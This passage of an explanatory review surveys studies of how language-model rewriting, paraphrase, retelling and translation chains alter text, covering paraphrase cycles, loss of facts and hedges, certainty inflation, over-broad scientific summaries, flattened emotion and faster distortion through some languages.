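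#### Why one hop can mislead

For one source text, under the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral-7B's rewrites looked less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first hop, but after nine hops Llama's were much less toxic. A developer who compared only single rewrites would choose Mistral, even for a product that rewrites its text many times. The order can change because the first score depends on how much a model changes the text in one rewrite, while later scores depend on the level of toxicity its repeated rewrites move toward. This result comes from one text with five chains per model, though, and across all the texts the two models' toxicity attractors didn't clearly differ.

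Broader evidence suggests that a single rewrite is a poor guide to what happens over a chain. In most combinations of model, instruction and property, the distribution of scores moved steadily away from where it had been after the first hop. Reading difficulty, for example, hardly changed after one rewrite but changed a great deal over a chain. ChatGPT's summaries, by contrast, changed most at the first step. A summary can drop most of what it will lose at once, whereas a small push in tone can repeat at every hop.

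Chains that alternated Mistral-7B with Llama 3 8B often, but not always, settled between the two models' positions.

### Paraphrases that repeat in cycles

Tone scores can stay flat while the wording keeps changing. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied wording by having eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences fifteen times in succession, with further tests on Chinese sentences and English paragraphs. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, although the researchers had expected the versions to become increasingly varied.

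In one chain, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round seven, the filibuster was a "safeguard" that stopped 51 senators from "dominating" the minority. In round eight, the model changed these words to "protection" and "overpowering", and in round nine it changed them back.

Wang and colleagues measured this with a periodicity score:

τ = 1 − average of *d*(*T*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ₋₂)

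Here *T*ᵢ is the text after round *i*, and *d* is the edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 to 1. A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. For English sentences, Qwen2.5-7B (a small Alibaba model) scored 0.86, GPT-4o-mini 0.83, GPT-4o 0.81 and Llama 3 70B 0.60.

A high score alone doesn't prove a cycle, because a text that has stopped changing also scores 1 and one that changes very slowly scores nearly as high. The researchers therefore compared every round with every other. Even-numbered rounds resembled one another, and so did odd-numbered rounds, as expected in a two-step cycle.

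Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B, so a model asked to reword B can easily return to A. As the rounds went on, the models could predict the previous version from the next about as easily as the next from the previous. Other reversible tasks behaved similarly, with scores of 0.87 for translation back and forth, 0.86 for polishing and 0.65 for making informal text formal. When a model saw the last two versions and had to write one that differed from both, it fell into a three-step cycle.

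The cycles were hard to disturb. Choosing at random among four prompts left the alternating pattern visible, as did switching among four models. Higher temperatures made the versions differ more, but the pattern remained until the output became nonsense. Other changes lowered the score without removing the pattern:

| Change | τ without it | τ with it |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed prompt demanding varied grammar and syntax | 0.80 | 0.67 |
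| Synonyms substituted in 5% of the text each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Random insertions or deletions in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Words swapped in 5% of the text | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Even the score of 0.67 means texts two rounds apart had an average edit distance of 0.33, about half the 0.68 between a text and its direct paraphrase.

The design favoured repetition because, by default, the researchers used the most probable of the model's ten candidates at each round as the input for the next. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycles, with little loss of meaning. The results therefore reflect a model's most probable wording more than ordinary use, where a system usually takes whatever the model produces.

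Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, repeatedly rephrased single sentences from books, film scripts and news, and counted a repetition only when two versions matched exactly. When the model always chose the most probable next word, chains soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". In this setting, a fixed rule is applied to a limited number of possible sentences, so it must eventually return to one it has already produced. The experiment shows how soon this happens.

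With ordinary random sampling, most chains didn't settle. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds at a temperature of 0.7. In the last fifty rounds, 66% to 76% of the chains, depending on the type of text, still produced at least one sentence new to the chain. Only 5% to 11% had narrowed to three or fewer versions.

Each of these chains also kept returning to the same roughly ten or eleven sentences, and spent only an estimated 26% to 38% of its time on others. Such a chain would look nearly cyclic when measured by edit distance but open-ended when measured by exact matching, so the two papers disagree less than their main findings suggest.

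Randomness can thus help a text lose the tone of its source, which raises attractor strength, while preventing the chain from repeating the same sentences.

### Stasis and sudden change

An average over many chains can look smooth even if individual chains move in jumps. Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, passed a children's story through fifty agents, each asked to retell a story it had supposedly heard as a child. The story stayed the same for stretches, then changed abruptly. From the 14th to the 41st retelling, it stayed within one group of similar versions. The word "magic" lasted almost throughout, while "learn" disappeared after the first few retellings.

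This was a single chain on a compressed model based on Mistral-7B, and the researchers call their results preliminary. But it shows why a long stable stretch doesn't prove that a story has reached its final state, since someone who stopped at the 40th retelling might have concluded that this one had settled.

A stranger jump occurred in the later experiment on tone, when Mistral-7B was continuing a text about making Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, more accessible. The number of hashtags rose from 12 to 283 in one hop, and thirty hops later the model was producing only hashtags with brief descriptions. The researchers removed such hashtags before the main analysis because a few extreme texts would have distorted the average lengths.

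### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the full fifty-hop tone experiment on the leading models of 2026. Geng and colleagues ran the closest follow-up on wording, but mainly used GPT-4o-mini. When they alternated it with the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash for fifty rounds, some sentences still recurred. For tone, Ghafouri and Ferrara found that texts retold by Gemini 3.0 Flash converged on moderate confidence and muted emotion, so the movement toward a default isn't confined to the older models.

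*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports attractors in conversation too, although models have more room to introduce new material in conversation than when asked to rephrase a text. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reviews research on models that repeatedly process their own output. In that research, repeated paraphrasing tended to bring texts closer together in meaning, while repeated negation tended to spread them apart. The instruction therefore affects both whether texts converge and how strongly.

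### Whether retelling makes text generic

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites a claim that AI pushes scholarly writing toward a "polished, generic register". It finds that controlled studies partly support this claim. When models are told to preserve meaning, the evidence is much stronger for a default register (a typical tone and style) than for default content.

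The four scores used by Perez and colleagues don't measure content, so they cannot show that it has become generic. The examples from GPT-3.5 are more informative. In one chain the content had become generic, since its advice about authentic relationships could have come from almost any source. The rephrased message had lost most of its details but was still recognisably about one quarrel.

Predictability is another common measure. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) measured the perplexity of rephrased texts, or how poorly a language model predicts their words. Texts rephrased by Llama were far more predictable than the originals and had more even sentence lengths. LLaDA, which generates text by a different method called diffusion, produced less predictable rephrasings that stayed closer to the source wording. However, a text can become more predictable without losing any facts, as when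 a colourful sentence about a meeting's time is rephrased as "The meeting starts at three."

Changes in vocabulary are similarly hard to interpret. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, revised student essays. On a scale where 0 means identical word frequencies, human revisions mostly differed from the first draft by 0.2 to 0.3, while the model's differed by 0.48 on average. This shows that the model replaced more of the writer's words, but not that the new words were more generic.

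*Voice Under Revision* (2026) studied personal narratives rewritten by language models and found that the vocabulary became more varied but less specific to each text. A simple count of distinct words would have made the writing look richer, even though the texts may have become harder to tell apart.

*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) describes how summaries lose emotional wording but become more factually correct as a model trains on human preferences. For example, a neutral statement of fact may replace a phrase such as "deeply concerning". Whether this matters depends on the source. Someone reading a summary of a customer complaint may need to know how strongly the customer felt.

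The best evidence on content comes from comparing whole collections of texts. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Some chains were all human and others all AI. Independent readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative, but all-AI stories written from the same prompt were closer to one another in meaning than all-human stories were. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on what they received, whereas people more often removed or transformed it.

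In a second study, a person wrote the plan and AI agents did everything else. The stories were more diverse than those from all-AI chains, and the extra diversity lasted through the later AI stages. This suggests that much of the sameness in all-AI chains came from the AI agents' initial ideas. The study's chains were short and every participant was trying to be creative, so the result may not carry over to fifty rounds of summarising.

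A direct test would be to have models retell many unrelated documents and check whether their content became more alike. It would also have to control for length, because short texts have fewer details to set them apart. Geng and colleagues counted the different sentences within one chain, which doesn't measure whether separate chains become more alike. That count can be high whether each chain rewords its own distinctive fact or they all reword the same platitude.

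## What survives a hundred retellings: facts, numbers, hedges and viewpoints

Scores for tone and wording don't measure which facts, doubts and opinions reach the end of a chain. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this with five kinds of material: a news story, claims of varying certainty, a balanced discussion, political arguments and emotional posts. For each starting text, they ran 100 chains of 100 hops, telling Gemini 3.0 Flash to "share the important parts" at every hop. They then added a 101st hop, in which they told the model to share the result with a human reader instead.

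A hundred chains from one article show precisely how this model changes that article under this instruction, but they are much weaker evidence about other articles or models. Most of the five experiments used only one or two topics.

### Facts in a news story

The news story reported that a city called Riverside would spend $4.7 million on renovating three libraries. An average of 8.8 of its 26 marked elements (34%) remained at hop 100, and about two-thirds of the elements had already disappeared by hop 20. If the elements had decayed at a uniform rate to 34%, about 81% would have remained at hop 20, so the curve looks much more like a mixture of fragile and durable elements.

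| Kind of element | In the story | Present at hop 100 | Half-life in hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% | over 100 |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% | over 100 |
| Money and quantities | $4.7 million, three libraries, 12,000 square feet, 35 jobs | over 50% | over 100 |
| Dates | Four, including September 2026 | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote | 6–3 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People | Three names | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
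| Percentages, quotations, duration | Seven, including 62% support | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims | Three, including an "unrealistic" timeline | under 25% | 1 |
| Hedges | "likely to increase", "acknowledged concerns" | under 25% | 1 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that chains keep the details that identify a story and remove the evidence and the doubts. The table fits this conclusion, but several of its rows are based on only one or two elements. Riverside is the only place name and also the subject of the story, so a city mentioned in passing might not last nearly as long. Position may also matter, since the city, the sum, the number of libraries and the council all appear in the opening paragraph, where news stories put their main facts.

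The losses probably slowed partly because the text was short, since a story of about 50 words leaves little to cut. A fixed set of durable elements can't be the whole reason, because each element would then survive in nearly all the chains or almost none, and the City Council survived in half and the vote in 30%.

The model shortened the story without adding filler, which would have lowered the density of marked elements. Instead, the density rose from about 13 per 100 words in the source to nearly 18 in the final texts. Rewriting the text for a human reader restored almost none of the lost elements, raising the average only from 8.7 to 8.8, as expected, since the model could no longer see the source.

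Deletion can still change the meaning of what remains. In the final text that Ghafouri and Ferrara print, the library project faces potential overruns "of up to 40%". In the source, 40% was the overrun on a parks project in 2019, which a councilman cited as a warning. The final text also dates the start of work to January 2024, although the source gave no year. A count of surviving elements would include both the 40% and January.

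Retelling can even lengthen a short source. One of the emotional posts, a 37-word announcement of a move to Seattle for a new job, grew to 60 words in the printed result. The writer is now looking for housing near a light rail line, which the original did not mention, and March 15 has changed from the last day at the old job to the first day at the new one. This is one selected example, but it suggests that the model deletes mainly from longer texts.

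The instruction also makes the 34% figure harder to interpret, because Gemini may have omitted some material only because it was told to select. The library result measures what Gemini keeps when it is repeatedly asked to select. A chain of agents told to copy could do far better, as Zeng's six-hop relays did with a strong model.

### Whether chains make claims more certain

Ghafouri and Ferrara interpret the rapid loss of hedges as "certainty inflation", in which a tentative claim loses its qualification. However, the library experiment counted particular phrases and did not score certainty. The printed final text omits "likely to increase" but still calls the overruns "potential". The loss of attribution is more serious. An opponent of the project called the timeline unrealistic in the source, but the final text lists a "high probability" of delay among the project's risks without saying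 who raised the concern.

Their second experiment measured certainty directly, using ten versions of a 55-to-60-word text about artificial sweeteners and weight. The link was "speculative" in the most cautious version and "mathematical fact" in the most extreme. The scores used a 0–10 scale from *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), which compared how well several models rate assertiveness and found that a fine-tuned GPT-4o was the most accurate.

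The ten versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended near 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest averages fell from 4.81 points to 0.60. The four most hedged versions gained between 0.51 and 1.78 points, while the five most assertive lost between 1.29 and 2.60. The assertive texts still finished slightly higher on average, at 4.54 compared with 4.29 for the hedged ones.

The most assertive texts moved furthest, and their starting points are enough to explain why. The most assertive text began 2.8 points above 4.4 and the most hedged began 2.0 points below it, so the assertive one had further to move. Ghafouri and Ferrara instead suggest that the model penalises overclaiming more than excessive caution.

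Texts with similar certainty scores can still disagree. One of the most hedged versions said that any effect of sweeteners on weight was hypothetical and that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". By the end of the chain, it reported "recent research" in which people typically cancel out the saved calories by eating more later in the day. The source mentions no such research. One of the most assertive versions ended up plainly stating that people use sweeteners to cut calories and manage their weight. The first text now casts doubt on sweeteners, while the second mildly favours them.

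The two experiments are compatible. If chains move every text toward moderate confidence, tentative claims will gain certainty and overconfident ones will lose it. Ordinary documents contain plenty of "may" and "likely" and very little "mathematical fact", so retelling would usually make them sound more certain.

It is less clear that 4.4 is a general default. All ten versions were about sweeteners, on which the evidence is mixed, and the model may have moved them toward what it had learned about that subject. Chains about a well-established fact might settle higher.

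### What one rewrite does to qualifications

Experiments that test a single rewrite cover far more texts. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and rewrite them as news. The models also paraphrased and simplified 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the source or the rewrite sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. On a sample of 240 pairs, it agreed with the human consensus more closely than the average individual annotator did, though the annotators agreed only weakly with one another.

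Expressed certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of the rewrites, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often on science and lowered it more often than it raised it on X-ray reports. Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear shifts, the rate for news rewriting, the worst task, fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%.

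Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences, and models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite also strengthened about a fifth of the sentences that were already confident, which a pull toward moderate confidence would not explain. The two sets of confident texts differ, however. A typical confident sentence in the X-ray reports is "The right lung is clear", while the confident texts about sweeteners contain boasts. If models default to plain statements, that would explain much of both results, because they would remove both hedges and boasts.

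Belem and colleagues also checked whether models strengthen the claims they are inclined to accept, and found no meaningful correlation. This is some evidence against the idea that the sweetener chains moved toward the model's own view of sweeteners, although it comes from single rewrites by different models.

In chains of five paraphrases, certainty in the scientific sentences changed mostly at the first paraphrase, while certainty in the X-ray sentences kept rising. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. In one example, the wording about fluid around the lungs changed from "could be" there to "may be present" and then to "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many uncertainty markers per hundred words as the scientific ones, so later paraphrases had more of them to weaken.

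Shortening explains part of the increase in certainty, since shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But when Belem and colleagues looked only at rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in about half of the news versions. Some models switched to stronger verbs, such as "discovered". So a request to select information cannot be the only cause of lost doubt in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains.

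Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the news items, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but on X-ray paraphrases the two models changed it at nearly the same rate. Human journalists changed the certainty of the same findings in 23.9% of cases, though they had worked under different conditions and with different information.

#### Findings that become too broad

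A summary can also drop the limits on a result. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. One abstract reported that two weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the doses, the placebo or the 26 weeks.

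Peters and Chin-Yee counted three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity or a reference to the people studied, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many summaries contained one after a simple request and after a request that warned the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

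| Model | Simple request | Warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The warning backfired for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

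These counts include some mild changes. For example, Peters and Chin-Yee counted it as broadening when the finding that coffee "did not" produce more irregular heartbeats was changed to "does not". The rates therefore overstate how often a summary would seriously mislead someone. The models are at least a year and a half old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The evidence conflicts on whether lowering the temperature helps preserve qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more certainty changes at temperature 0, and most of the additional changes were increases. The first experiment measured scope, the second measured certainty, and they used different models, so a setting that preserves one kind of qualification may not preserve the other.

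#### Naming the qualification in the prompt

A more specific instruction can help where a general request for accuracy does not. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the degree of certainty as well as the meaning, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced. Certainty still changed in about 40% of the scientific rewrites, so the instruction's main effect was to remove the bias toward greater certainty.

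In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026) saw a larger improvement on a different task. They asked GPT-5.2 for advice on invented cases covered by bowel-disease guidelines. Its advice agreed with the guidelines on 54 of 59 recommendations, but its wording was suitably cautious for only 5 of the 15 weak ones. When the prompt asked the model to consider the strength of each recommendation and the quality of the evidence, the wording was appropriate for 56 of the 59. The model was answering questions and had no guideline text to retell, so this mainly shows that it can express these distinctions when asked.

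Qualifications outside science are just as easy to lose. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) gives an example in which a user tells a coding assistant to "use type hints everywhere", and the summary drops "everywhere", recording only a preference for a consistent style with type hints. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a similar loss between agents, where an approval is still recorded as missing but no longer as mandatory before sending something.

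*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges, while formal hedges became somewhat more common. Counting only one type would therefore misrepresent how much doubt had survived.

### From viewpoints to frameworks

Ghafouri and Ferrara's third experiment mainly examined attribution. The source text described three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data. One stressed the benefits of wide access, another the risks of misuse, and the third the effect on public trust. The text presented each as a view that people hold and said that every approach involved trade-offs.

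By hop 100, the texts retained an average of 0.91 of the source's three perspectives. Words such as "framework" and "pillars" had risen from 3.39 to 5.91 per hundred words, and instructional wording such as "ensure" and "prioritize" had nearly tripled. The texts contained an average of 1.13 numbered lists or similar structures, although the source had none. Only 59% of the texts still included the point that every solution involved trade-offs.

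The figure of 0.91 probably overstates the loss of ideas, because a perspective counted as present only if at least two keywords from its list remained. The printed final text is a numbered list of three trade-offs, such as "Trust vs. Effectiveness". Most of the original considerations are still recognisable in it, but they are no longer attributed to anyone. A reader could learn that trust and effectiveness conflict without learning that people disagree about which should come first.

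The chains also split into two groups, which the averages don't show. A model rated each text from 1 (purely viewpoints) to 5 (purely framework), and the average rose from 1.33 to 3.29. The final scores had a standard deviation of 1.88, close to the largest possible for that average, so most of them must lie near the two ends of the scale. Many chains had turned almost entirely into frameworks, while many others had hardly changed.

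The finding that the chains did not start to take sides needs the same qualification. The average score on a similar scale for advocacy rose only from 1.04 to 1.88, which Ghafouri and Ferrara treat as staying balanced. But the standard deviation was 1.46, so a minority of the texts must have scored high.

### Arguments in competition

The fourth experiment used two political questions: whether to allow apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes, and whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Each source gave one "strong" and one "weak" argument on each side. The labels followed research by the political scientists Chong and Druckman on which considerations come readily to people's minds. On the campus question, free speech and physical safety were the strong arguments, and educational value and the university's reputation were the weak ones. Ghafouri and Ferrara had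 a language model confirm the labels but did not have people rate these texts.

Each argument's score was the share of eight listed words and phrases still present. When all four arguments were retold together, the strong ones scored 0.25 and the weak ones 0.14 after 100 retellings. When each was retold alone, the gap roughly halved for housing, from 0.075 to 0.04, and slightly reversed for the campus speaker. For example, the reputation argument scored 0.38 alone and 0.15 with the others, while the free speech argument scored 0.18 alone and 0.27 with the others. Political direction made little difference, as arguments in favour averaged 0.19 and those against averaged 0.20.

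Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that the chain acts as a filter for quality when arguments compete, but the result may instead reflect how their word lists score each argument's label. The printed final text on the campus speaker names four "pillars" (Free Expression, Educational Value, Physical Safety and Institutional Reputation) and gives no reasoning for any of them. The free speech list includes both "free expression" and "expression", so the label alone earns two points out of eight. The safety label also earns two, because its list includes both "physical safety" and "safety". The labels for the two weak arguments earn one point each.

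A text that treats all four arguments identically would therefore score 0.25 for each strong one and 0.125 for each weak one. This gap of 0.125 is close to the 0.133 that Ghafouri and Ferrara report for this question. Chains that reduce a debate to a list of labels could produce most of the strong arguments' apparent advantage without favouring any argument. The housing lists have similar overlaps, and a fair test would need lists without overlaps.

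Even on the published scores, there is only limited evidence that competition hurts weak arguments more than strong ones. Weak arguments lost an average of 15 percentage points when they appeared alongside other arguments, and strong ones lost 3, but with only eight arguments in total, the difference was not statistically significant.

### Emotion, and the final rewrite

To study how retelling affects emotion, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five posts about leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle, ranging from a flat announcement to one that opens "I'M SHAKING". A language model rated their emotional intensity on a scale from 1 to 7. All five ratings fell over 100 retellings, from 6.75 to 3.65 for the most intense post and from 2.30 to 1.06 for the flattest.

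The posts did not converge as closely as the sweetener texts. The second most intense post fell from 5.05 to 1.50, finishing below a post that had started at 3.16. Ghafouri and Ferrara take this as a sign that the model suppresses strong emotion in particular, but they used only one post at each level, so the reversal may reflect something about that post. When they combined all five posts in one text, the gap between its most and least emotional parts shrank from 4.54 points to 1.29.

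In the printed version of the most intense post, the writer has become "the user", who is feeling "a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety". The text now reports the emotion as a fact about someone else.

A second set of posts told much the same story with five different emotions. A language model chose the main emotion of each text from those five.

| Original emotion | Same emotion at hop 100 | Same emotion after the rewrite for a human |
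|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 96% | 27% |
| Anger | 94% | 59% |
| Joy | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 4% | 1% |

Most of the disgusted posts ended up classified as hopeful (61%) or anxious (33%). Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that basic emotions survive while more complex ones do not, but the best-known lists of basic emotions include disgust. Another possible explanation is the events in the posts. The angry writer was forced out of the job, which is a reason for anger even when described in mild language. The disgusted writer was "finally escaping" to a new job, and the disgust lay almost entirely in insults such as "revolting cesspool", so without them the story is about a fresh start.

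The judge also couldn't label a text neutral. It had to give a toned-down announcement of a new job one of the five labels, and "hope" may have been the nearest. For the same reason, a 96% survival rate for anxiety doesn't mean the anxiety remained strong.

The biggest change to the anxious posts came at hop 101, when the model rewrote them for a human reader. In that step, 55% of them became mainly hopeful, as did 37% of the angry posts. Ghafouri and Ferrara attribute this to training that rewards models for being helpful, which may lead them to present bad feelings to people in an encouraging way. They didn't test that explanation, and the audience wasn't the only thing that changed. The last instruction also specified a single version and dropped the request for the important parts. Running the same instruction with another AI agent as the recipient would show whether the audience made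 the difference.

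## How translation, instructions and model choice change the rate of distortion

Ghafouri and Ferrara used one model and one basic instruction, so their survival figures can't show how much the choice of model or instruction matters. Mohamed and colleagues varied both, along with the language the text passed through. In their main experiment, the source of the lorry story, a model translated an English text into a second language and back 100 times in a row. They used 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news from 2024.

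The standard prompt asked the model to preserve all the original meaning. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the text translated back into English with the original and gave it a FActScore, the share of its statements that the original supports.

### Differences between languages

The table shows the average change in FActScore per round trip for the news articles.

| Second language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
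|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

Llama's score fell more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Mistral's score fell about twice as fast as Llama's in most languages and more than three times as fast in Vietnamese.

These figures are useful for ranking the languages, but multiplying them by the number of round trips doesn't give the total change in score. FActScore runs from 0 to 1, so its average change over a hundred round trips can't exceed 0.01 per trip, yet seven of the twelve values in the table are larger than that. The averages presumably give extra weight to the early trips, when scores fall fastest.

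Mohamed and colleagues had expected languages similar to English to preserve more information, and they describe their results as a divide between Latin and non-Latin scripts. But Mistral lost more through Vietnamese, which uses the Latin alphabet, than through Chinese in all three collections. The researchers also suggest that models distort text most in the languages least represented in their training data. This fits the Vietnamese results better and could explain why the same language caused more distortion with one model than with the other, though they didn't test it directly.

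### Chains with several languages and models

In a further experiment, each round translated the text through two or four other languages, in random order, and then back into English. A randomly chosen model did each translation. One of the experiment's three versions also used Gemma-2-9B, a slightly larger model from Google.

| Languages besides English | Models | Translations per round | FActScore after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
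|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral | 3 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai | Llama, Mistral, Gemma | 3 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai, Chinese, German | Llama, Mistral | 5 | 0.054 | 0.04 |

After ten rounds, the original supported only 5% to 8% of the statements in the resulting text.

Several features of the design explain such a fast collapse. Ten rounds contained 30 or 50 translations, compared with 20 in a chain that used one other language. Every round went through Thai, the most damaging language. Mistral, the weaker of the two main models, did a third or a half of the translations. Some translations were also directly between two non-English languages, such as French and Thai, and small models may handle these worse than translations to or from English.

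Mohamed and colleagues conclude that more complex chains often distort more, but in their figures the extra distortion seems to come mainly from Thai. When Llama and Mistral took random turns translating only between English and Thai, the average change was −0.035 per round. The chains with more languages averaged about the same, between −0.034 and −0.038. Adding Chinese and German increased the number of translations per round by two-thirds but lowered the score after ten rounds only from 0.063 to 0.054. The scores were already close to their minimum by then, which could hide a larger difference in the early rounds.

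Mixing two models usually gave worse results than using the better one alone. In French, the mixed chain lost facts at about the same rate as Mistral alone. In Thai, its rate of −0.035 was slightly better than Mistral's −0.038 but far worse than Llama's −0.018. Using Llama for about half the translations in that chain closed only about 15% of the gap between the two models. This makes sense because later models in the chain don't see the original, so even a good translator can't correct earlier errors.

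The researchers also had the models rephrase 30 news articles in English. Llama and Mistral together distorted the articles more than either did alone, and all three models together distorted them the most. One possible reason is that a single model eventually reaches wording that it no longer changes much, while a second model that tends to word things differently keeps changing it. But in the translation chains, adding Gemma slightly slowed the loss, so the effect of an extra model depends on the task and on how good the model is.

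### Temperature and the wording of the prompt

Mohamed and colleagues tested the effect of temperature by having Llama repeatedly translate 30 news articles into French and back. At a temperature just above zero, the factual score dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then stayed level. Higher temperatures caused larger losses, and at a temperature of 1 the score was still falling at the end of the chain.

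The text stabilizes at temperatures near zero because there is so little randomness that once a round trip returns it unchanged, later ones will too. Any mistakes from the first few trips remain, but new ones stop appearing.

One article was about fines that UEFA, European football's governing body, had imposed on the English and Irish football associations. After a hundred round-trip translations at a temperature near zero, the text gave the booing of the two national anthems as the reason. At 0.5, the text said someone had "insulted" the anthems, and at 0.75 it described the anthems themselves as offensive. At 1, it gave unspecified "incidents" before the match as the reason.

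The researchers also compared three prompts on 30 news articles. In the simplest, they asked only for a translation. In the standard prompt, they also asked the model to preserve all the meaning, and in the strictest they told it not to add, omit or modify any detail and to keep the tone as close as possible. More of the facts survived with stricter prompts.

Mohamed and colleagues call distortion "unavoidable", which is too strong a conclusion from this evidence. All their models had between seven and nine billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and they acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. Zeng's strong model lost almost nothing over six hops when its task was to pass everything on. Even the small Llama model stopped losing facts after two round trips when the temperature was near zero. The experiments do show that small models can badly distort a text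 even when instructed to preserve all of its meaning.

### Instructions that build in the result

If the wording of a prompt changes the rate of distortion, it can also determine what an experiment appears to find. *The PIMMUR Principles*, an audit of simulations that use language models to stand in for human societies, tested this with the telephone game. The researchers passed each of 20 texts from the original rumour experiment through a chain of 15 GPT-3.5 agents, five times under each of three instructions, for a total of 300 chains. The first instruction was the original request for accuracy, the second was simply to relay the message, and the third was to be as inaccurate as possible.

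Similarity to the original fell by an additional 0.011 per hop without the request for accuracy. Over 15 hops, that would add up to a gap of about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical. Results did not differ significantly between the plain instruction and the instruction to be inaccurate.

The first comparison is better evidence than the second that the prompt produced the original experiment's high fidelity. The estimated difference between plain relaying and deliberate inaccuracy was 0.044, plus or minus about 0.05, which is too imprecise to show that a model told simply to relay a message distorts it as much as one told to distort it. The experiment also measured fidelity by embedding similarity, which can miss a changed figure or a missing "not".

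Whether the request for accuracy is a flaw depends on the purpose of the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* objects to an instruction if the simulation could run without it but would probably no longer show the reported effect. By that standard, a researcher who wants to know whether simulated people garble rumours shouldn't tell them to be accurate. A developer who wants a reliable chain of agents has good reason to ask for accuracy, and the replication is evidence that a short instruction helps.

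The same standard applies to the other experiments, including the request to share the important parts and the looser tasks in which Perez and colleagues found stronger attraction. A measured rate of distortion therefore applies to a particular combination of model and instruction, and a plain instruction such as "relay the message" is another condition to test.

### Editing a document and reversing the edit

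The translation and telephone experiments used small or old models and mostly short texts. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models, including some of the strongest available in early 2026, on longer working documents. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real files of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and covers 52 kinds of document, including Python code, accounts, recipes and sheet music.

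Each test pairs an edit with an instruction to reverse it. In one example, a model receives a non-profit organisation's accounts and splits them into separate files by type of expense. In a new session with no memory of the first, it receives those files and merges them back into one list in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original accounts. In symbols,

*t* = *M*(*s*; *x*→) and *ŝ* = *M*(*t*; *x*←)

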